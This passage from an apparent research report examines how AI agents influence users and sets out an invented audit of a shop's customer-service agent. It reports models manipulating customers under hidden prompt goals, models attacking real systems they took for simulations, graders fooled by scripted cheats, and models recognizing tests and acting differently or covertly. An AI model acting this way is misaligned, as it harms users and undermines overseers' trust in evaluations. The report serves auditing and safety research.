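Newer work also supports using purpose-built simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with the much more capable GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. This held for each of the nine unfamiliar models that played the user in testing, though these test users were still simulated.

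*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained tool-using agents with simulated users who withheld information that the reward depended on. These agents served such users no better than agents trained with forthcoming users did. One possible reason is that an agent can learn to draw information out only if the user sometimes gives it. If the user never reveals a necessary fact, every attempt fails and training has nothing to reinforce.

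### Guiding a user who shares control

In technical support, the agent often needs the user to do something it can't do itself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated customers of a phone company. The agent can look up accounts and change settings such as roaming, but only the user can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. The paper models this as a *decentralized* partially observable Markov decision process, in which two parties with different actions and observations change one shared state. Success depends on the final state, such as whether mobile data works, so the agent has to influence the phone through the user.

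Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a user, giving the agent all the tools, to separate reasoning from guidance. Working through a user lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points. The comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of guiding people, because the agent working alone also received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success. In another test, giving the agent the full list of necessary steps raised its scores when it worked with a user, so planning was also part of the difficulty.

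Those models date from early 2025. The best models now score about 99% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, so the gap there can be at most about one point. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this test in its overall index with a harder one set in banking.

A high score shows that an agent can guide this simulated user, who uses the phone's tools only when the agent asks. This restriction made the simulator more reliable, as Barres and colleagues intended. Annotators found simulator errors in 16% of the phone-support conversations, compared with 40% in a retail test that relied more on written instructions. But real customers may refuse, misunderstand or do something else first. The score also depends only on the phone's final state, so an agent that put undue pressure on the user would score as well as one that gave clear instructions, if both got the phone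 working.

### Influence that comes from pretraining and prompts

One objection to explaining a language model's behaviour by its training setup is that the factorization used in reinforcement learning only partly determines what the model acts to influence. Unlike the feed in the earlier examples, which had no information about readers until it was trained, a language model has already learned from human writing how people respond to flattery, fear and advice. A prompt can also give it a new goal in one sentence.

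Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They tested 15 models as customer assistants without training them further. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they first asked a model which of two options it recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one case, a customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

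Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that promoted it rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with a one-sentence goal. It reached 69.3% when the prompt also offered points for success and told the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues paired each customer who mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, with one who said the opposite. In the open models, the one-sentence goal increased the use of the customer's finances as an argument by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it was not an issue. For emotional distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The models did not target every weakness, since they exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

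The experiment measured what assistants wrote, not what customers did. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which people's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold when advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, that study of 10,101 participants found that how often a model tries to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

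A prompt can make a released model influence users even if training gave it no credit for doing so. Methods such as MONA remove an incentive from training, but they do not remove what the model already knows or limit what an operator can later ask of it.

The training setup still matters. Williams and colleagues made a mostly harmless chatbot manipulative by training it on ratings, and Suh and colleagues got different assistants from the same model by changing only the simulator. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a prompt produced about 60% of the improvement in documents but only about a quarter of the improvement in mathematics, and training produced the rest. Models also respond differently to the same prompt. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% when the goal was stated plainly. The newer model's developer evidently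 changed something, but the results don't show what.

Prompts can also give a model false beliefs about what its actions affect. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes tests in which its models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. The models attacked some of these systems and tended to discount evidence that the systems were real.

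A model could in principle correct such beliefs by trying actions and observing the results. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a related skill by training small models on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Reinforcement learning and imitation of a standard algorithm both improved average results, but the trained models were more likely than the originals to stop exploring too early and abandon the best option after a few bad results. An agent with that habit may also give up on an action before learning what that action can change.

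The experiment did not test whether models can tell which variables they control. In a bandit problem, choosing an option never changes the rewards it will give later, and the models saw only how often they had chosen each option and its average reward. If an option had given a larger reward each time the agent chose it, the average would have hidden the trend, and the agent could not have distinguished its own influence from luck.

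## How to audit an agentic system for controllability assumptions

An agent may not be able to tell which variables it controls, but the people who train it can investigate. The five-step audit described here is this report's own synthesis. Researchers have published several of its parts, but the whole procedure is untested.

| Step | Task | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the variables the agent might affect | Common practice, with a list adapted here to agents |
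| 2 | Draw the actual influences and the ones training credits | Causal influence diagrams are established; this side-by-side comparison is a synthesis |
| 3 | Classify the mismatches | Synthesis |
| 4 | Test the doubtful arrows | Randomized trials, the Bayesian test and off-policy evaluation are established; retraining with a link cut turns a published definition into a test |
| 5 | Document the choices | Reward Reports, a published template |

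An illustrative case runs through all five steps. The case and its numbers are invented. An online shop uses a language-model agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders and refund up to $50 without approval. It also writes a note about each customer, which it reads the next time that customer gets in touch. The shop trains the agent on conversations with a user simulator. Each conversation is one episode, and everything the agent writes in it gets credit for the final reward

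$$R = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,g$$

Here $s$ is the customer's satisfaction score and $g$ is a model grader's score for following shop policy, both between 0 and 1. Every month, the shop fine-tunes the simulator on recent real conversations and trains a new version of the agent. It releases the new version if real customers rate it more highly than the old one.

### Step 1: list the variables

The auditor lists everything that each of the agent's actions might change, including things that don't affect the reward and things that happen after the episode. For the shop, the list includes what customers believe about their rights, whether they expect refunds, the memory notes, the order files and the grader's score. It also includes a separate fraud-checking agent that reads the same notes, and the conversations that will train the next simulator.

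Variables that seem exogenous belong on the list too, because that assumption may need checking. For example, the agent can affect the number of product faults, even though they seem independent of it, because the shop's engineers learn about faults from its reports. If the agent pays refunds without reporting the faults, more of them will occur later.

### Step 2: draw two graphs

The first graph shows what affects what in the world. For the shop, it contains these paths:

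- refund → satisfaction
- refund → expectation of refunds → later requests
- reply → customer's beliefs → satisfaction and later purchases
- note → the agent's next conversation with that customer
- note → the fraud-checking agent's decisions
- reply or note → grader's score
- fault report → repairs → later faults
- conversation → simulator → next version of the agent

The second graph shows only the influence that training credits. To draw it, the auditor starts at each reward term and works backwards through the training code to find the actions that the term makes more or less likely. In the shop, all credit stops at the end of the conversation. Refunds and replies get credit for satisfaction. Replies also get credit for the grader's score, as do notes, because the grader reads them. Training therefore rewards notes that look good to the grader, whether or not they help in the next conversation.

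Outer loops should have their own arrows, perhaps dashed. The shop's monthly release decision, for example, favours whatever raises real customers' ratings during the trial. If each customer stays with the same version throughout the trial, this includes effects that carry over from one conversation to the next.

The path test of Everitt and colleagues, applied to the second graph, then shows which variables the agent may have a control incentive over.

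### Step 3: classify the mismatches

The auditor compares the two graphs with what the designers want and sorts the problems into three groups.

- **Credited but unwanted.** A $30 goodwill refund that raises satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to the reward, and its cost appears nowhere. This group also includes effects that exist only in the simulator. Simulated customers might calm down whenever the agent mentions that it has "escalated" the case, while real customers would want to know what happens next.
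- **Wanted but uncredited.** A good note saves the customer from repeating the whole story next time, and a fault report prevents later complaints. Neither benefit reaches the reward before the episode ends.
- **Real but unnoticed.** Refunds may teach customers to ask for more refunds. Their requests then enter the simulator's training data, and the next agent learns to serve customers who expect refunds. Nobody at the shop intended this cycle or measures it.

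The mathematics does not determine which effects are wanted, so the shop has to decide, for example, whether its agent may talk customers into accepting store credit. Credited but unwanted effects usually deserve attention first, because further training tends to strengthen them.

### Step 4: randomize actions and watch the next state

The most direct way to find out whether an action affects a variable is to vary the action at random. Suppose shop policy allows either a refund or a replacement for a certain complaint. The shop chooses between them at random for 100 customers and records who asks for a refund in the next 60 days. Of the 50 customers who got a refund, 30 ask for another one, compared with 15 of the 50 who got a replacement and later ask for a refund.

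Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, provide a test for such data. Their null hypothesis $H_0$ is the assumption behind a contextual bandit, that actions do not affect the next state:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Under the alternative $H_1$, the next state depends on the action in at least one state. The test calculates how probable the data are under each hypothesis, averaged over all the transition probabilities that the hypothesis allows. The probability that actions have no effect is then

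$$P(H_0 \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{1+K}, \qquad K = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)\,P(H_0)}$$

In the shop's case there are two actions and two outcomes. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and so are the two hypotheses, then

$$K = \frac{101\,\binom{100}{45}}{51^2\,\binom{50}{30}\binom{50}{15}} \approx 22$$

The probability that the choice has no effect falls from 50% to about 4%. A designer who had been 95% sure that refunds don't change later behaviour would still be 46% sure, so the audit should record the prior along with the result.

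Small effects are much harder to detect. If 24 customers ask again after a refund and 21 after a replacement, the probability of no effect rises from 50% to 77%. With 2,000 customers in each group, the same 6-point difference would bring that probability below 2%. The auditor should also report the size of the difference, because a test on a small sample can make "no effect" look more likely even when there is an effect.

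Zhang and colleagues built the test into a learning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the algorithm uses a bandit method with probability $P(H_0 \mid \text{data})$ and a method for full decision processes otherwise. They tried it in two simulated problems. In one, a swimmer has to keep going against a current to reach a large reward. In the other, a health app decides when to send messages encouraging users to walk, and a badly timed message can make a user lose interest. The combined algorithm did better than the bandit method where actions affected later states, and better than the full decision process method where they did not.

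The health app test left out the weather and the time of day because messages obviously can't affect them. Leaving them out reduces the amount of data needed, but the probability that messages had no effect still fell slowly, because messages changed the next state much less than swimming did. With an even weaker effect, the full method sometimes did better than the combined algorithm, which took too long to discover that actions mattered.

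The test assumes that transition probabilities stay the same over time and, currently, that the number of states is limited. An auditor has to reduce a customer's situation to a few categories, and the test won't detect an effect that doesn't move anyone between them. A search based on mutual information, like the one by Dietterich and colleagues, can cover more variables at once, but it also depends on how much the actions varied.

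### Step 4, continued: retrain with one link cut

A randomized trial can show that an action has an effect, but not that the agent learned to use that effect. Auditors can test whether it did with Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited user tampering, but only if they train the comparison policy it describes, which is learned in a setting where recommendations do not affect preferences.

To test whether the agent learned to use refunds to raise its ratings, the shop changes its simulator. A program now removes any goodwill refund, and the customer's reaction to it, from a copy of the conversation, and the simulated customer rates that copy. Everything else stays the same. Because training runs also differ by chance, the shop trains three agents in the original simulator and three in the changed one. The first three give goodwill refunds for 38%, 40% and 41% of eligible complaints,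 and the other three for 17%, 18% and 20%. The gap between the groups is far larger than the differences within each, so the agent did learn in training to use refunds to raise its ratings.

The remaining 18% or so may be sensible refunds, or a habit from pretraining that both groups share. Cutting a link measures only what this round of training added. The comparison also doesn't show how real customers react, since both groups trained in a simulator.

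Retraining takes a lot of compute. Testing six links with three runs each, plus three ordinary runs for comparison, takes 21 training runs. A smaller model needs less compute but may be too weak to find a strategy that the full model would learn, so finding no difference would not be reassuring. This test is best reserved for links where the harm would be serious.

### Step 4, continued: vary the horizon, the credit rule and the simulator

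The shop can recalculate credit on stored conversations before retraining. Suppose that, for one complaint, a refund scores 0.85, but the simulated follow-up conversation scores 0.55 because the customer is disappointed not to get another refund. A replacement scores 0.75 in both conversations. GRPO favours the refund when only the first conversation counts and the replacement when both count. This check takes little compute, but it shows only the direction of the first update, not the policy that training would eventually produce.

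If the direction changes, the shop can retrain with episodes of two conversations. Training then credits the agent's notes for what happens in the next conversation. This should make the notes more useful, but it also creates a control incentive over later customers' moods and expectations. The auditor should check the new notes for both effects. If the shop also selects among versions, unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues can show in advance whether such an outer loop tends to bring hidden incentives back.

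Training the agent with a second simulator helps to separate strategies that work on people from those that work only on one program. If the agent says "escalated" constantly after training with one simulator and rarely after training with another, it is probably exploiting a quirk of the first. Two simulators based on the same model may share the quirk, so at least one should come from a different source, such as a model fine-tuned on real customers' messages.

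The grader needs a separate check. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes rewards that depend only on evidence the agent cannot write. Before using a task for training, its designers run prepared solutions through the grader. Two honest solutions must earn the full reward of 1, and several that cheat must earn nothing. The shop could script one conversation where the agent claims to have checked an order without looking it up, and another where the note praises the agent's own work. If the grader scores these highly, training will reward the agent for describing good service instead of providing it.

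### Step 4, continued: estimate effects from logs

Some actions are too risky or expensive to try on real customers. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The simplest version gives each recorded conversation the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action on turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the conversation up to that point. The customer's responses cancel out of this ratio because their probabilities depend on what the agent did, whichever policy chose it. Researchers normally use these weights to average the reward. An auditor can use them to average another variable, such as refund requests in the next 60 days.

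Logs only contain information about actions the old agent took. If it paid refunds above $30 for 2% of eligible complaints, and a new version would always pay them, each complaint that received such a refund gets a weight of 50. Only 100 out of 5,000 eligible complaints contribute to the estimate. If the old agent never paid such refunds, the logs contain nothing about their effects.

Longer conversations make the weights unmanageable. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight is 1,024. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that these weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude for real language-model agents. Instead of weighting the old agent's logs, they used them to train a model of the environment and let the new agent act in it step by step.

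They tested the method on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The rank correlation between its ordering of the policies and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.82 across six comparisons and never fell below 0.67. The averages for five older methods ranged from −0.61 to 0.48.

The test was fairly easy, however. In five of the six comparisons, the method ranked five versions of an agent that differed only in how often they acted at random, from never to always. Choosing between two competent agents is probably harder. The estimates are also uncertain because there were so few versions. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues note that they measured rankings, not the accuracy of the predicted values. A shop could use such a method to choose which versions to try first, but not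 to establish whether repeat refund requests would rise by 2 points or by 20.

A learned model of the environment also has its own controllability assumptions. If it is trained on logs that contain only one conversation per customer, it can't represent how a refund affects that customer's next conversation.

### What the shop would change

The table lists the main results of the illustrative audit. All of the findings are invented.

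| Variable | Assumption in the design | Test | Finding | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A higher score means better service | Retrain with the refund link cut | Goodwill refunds fall from about 40% to 18% of eligible complaints | Subtract the cost of goodwill refunds from the reward |
| Expectation of refunds | A refund affects only the present conversation | Randomize refunds and replacements | 60% ask for another refund, compared with 30% after a replacement | Count repeat requests when deciding which version to release |
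| Memory notes | A note the grader likes is a useful note | Train on two conversations per episode | More notes record what the agent has tried, but some mark customers who will accept less than they are owed | Credit the next conversation, ban such remarks and let customers read their notes |
| Grader's score | The grader can tell whether the agent did the work | Scripted cheats | 7 of 10 cheats get high scores | Check claims against the log of tool calls |
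| Customers' beliefs | Simulated customers react like real ones | Change the simulator | "Escalated" appears in 45% of conversations with one simulator and 6% with another | Replace the first simulator |
| Future training data | Recent logs show what customers are like anyway | Train one simulator on logs from before the agent's launch | Agents trained with the newer simulator give more refunds | Keep the older simulator as a fixed comparison |

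Some of these changes create new incentives, so the audit has to continue after they are made. If the shop subtracted the cost of every refund, the agent would gain by refusing refunds that customers are legally owed. The shop should subtract only goodwill refunds, and it has to identify them from its own records, because an agent that labelled its own refunds could avoid the deduction by marking goodwill refunds as legally owed.

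### Step 5: document the choices

Designers often make a controllability assumption in one line of code, and a year later nobody remembers it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for documenting such assumptions. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, what it optimizes, its relationship to the people and institutions around it, how it works, how the designers evaluate it, and how they will maintain it.

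Several of the template's questions closely fit this kind of audit. The template asks for the planning horizon, any measures that designers use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, and how they filter, reweight or discard data. The most relevant question is which dynamics the optimization includes and which it leaves outside "as drift". For the shop, the optimization includes customers' reactions within a conversation but leaves out their growing expectation of refunds.

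Gilbert and colleagues use the term "exogenous feedback" for a system's effects on the world that its specification leaves out. In this report's terms, the affected variables are endogenous, but the designer models them as exogenous. Gilbert and colleagues consider such feedback unavoidable in practice, because no designer can include everything a system might affect.

For this reason, a Reward Report is meant to change over time. It states how often the designers will review it, which events will trigger an earlier review, and what they have changed and why. The shop might require a new review if more than 40% of customers who got a refund ask for another within 60 days. The questions in an example report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who can veto its operation.

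Newer forms of documentation cover other aspects of agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) lists Reward Reports among existing frameworks but finds no equivalent for agentic systems. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), describes 30 widely used agents, including their autonomy, evaluation and safety. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a record of the binding rules that an agent must follow in use. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners ask for "agent cards" that list an agent's tools, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. The list of tools would help with step 1, but listing a refund tool doesn't show which uses of it were rewarded in training.

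*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) deals with the evidence behind an agent's scores. A rollout card contains the full record of each run, the rule used to score the records, and a list of what that rule leaves out. The shop's card would list everything after the conversation as left out of the satisfaction score. An auditor could then rescore the same records with a different credit rule.

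A review by Masters and colleagues of 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents shows why such records are needed. None of the repositories reported, alongside its main score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. When Masters and colleagues scored the same stored outputs under different rules, results moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. On one benchmark of tool use, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor who compares two versions of an agent therefore has to keep the scoring rule fixed, or a change in the rule may cause the difference in their scores.

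Reward Reports remain the closest match for documenting controllability assumptions because they explicitly cover the objective, the horizon and the effects left out. Rollout cards complement them by preserving the evidence. Both would be more useful with the two graphs from step 2, including a date and a reason for each missing arrow.

### Arrows that nobody drew

The audit depends on its first graph, which is itself an assumption. Step 4 tests only the arrows that somebody thought to question. If nobody at the shop realizes that the fraud-checking agent reads the notes, nobody will test whether a careless remark causes it to block an innocent customer. Broad monitoring can help, as can asking support staff and customers what has changed, but neither guarantees that the graph includes every arrow.

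The arrows in a causal diagram can also change over time, which Everitt and colleagues warn such diagrams struggle to represent. An agent that gains a new tool, or enough skill to write its own programs, can affect variables that were out of reach when the auditor drew the diagram. The auditor should therefore revisit step 1 after each new tool or major model update.

### When the agent recognizes the audit

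A test can also mislead if the agent recognizes it and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. For each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable a test is alongside its results. They also note that a model that recognizes a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

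Reading a model's reasoning is an increasingly poor way to tell whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

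Donnelly and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect this recognition from the model's internal activity. The sign is an imperfect label, especially for agents. In 13.5% of runs on one set of agent tasks, the original model wrote that it suspected a test, while the trained model used the sign in only 0.2%.

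Recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. But in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The effect of recognizing a test evidently depends on the model and the task, so each audit has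 to measure it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference between a behaviour's rate in test-like settings, $P_T$, and its rate in settings close to real use, $P_D$:

$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer promises a rate of at most 10% in use. If the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, it is 25% and the promise is false. They also prove that you cannot work out this difference from an average over both settings. A model that misbehaves in every test and never in use has the same average, 50%, as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

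The shop could compare the rate of goodwill refunds in its simulated audit with the rate in similar real conversations. A gap would show that the simulated rate doesn't apply to real use, but it would not prove that the agent recognized the simulation, since real customers may be more insistent. The randomized trial of refunds and replacements is less exposed to this problem because it takes place in ordinary customer conversations, where the agent has no artificial test to recognize.
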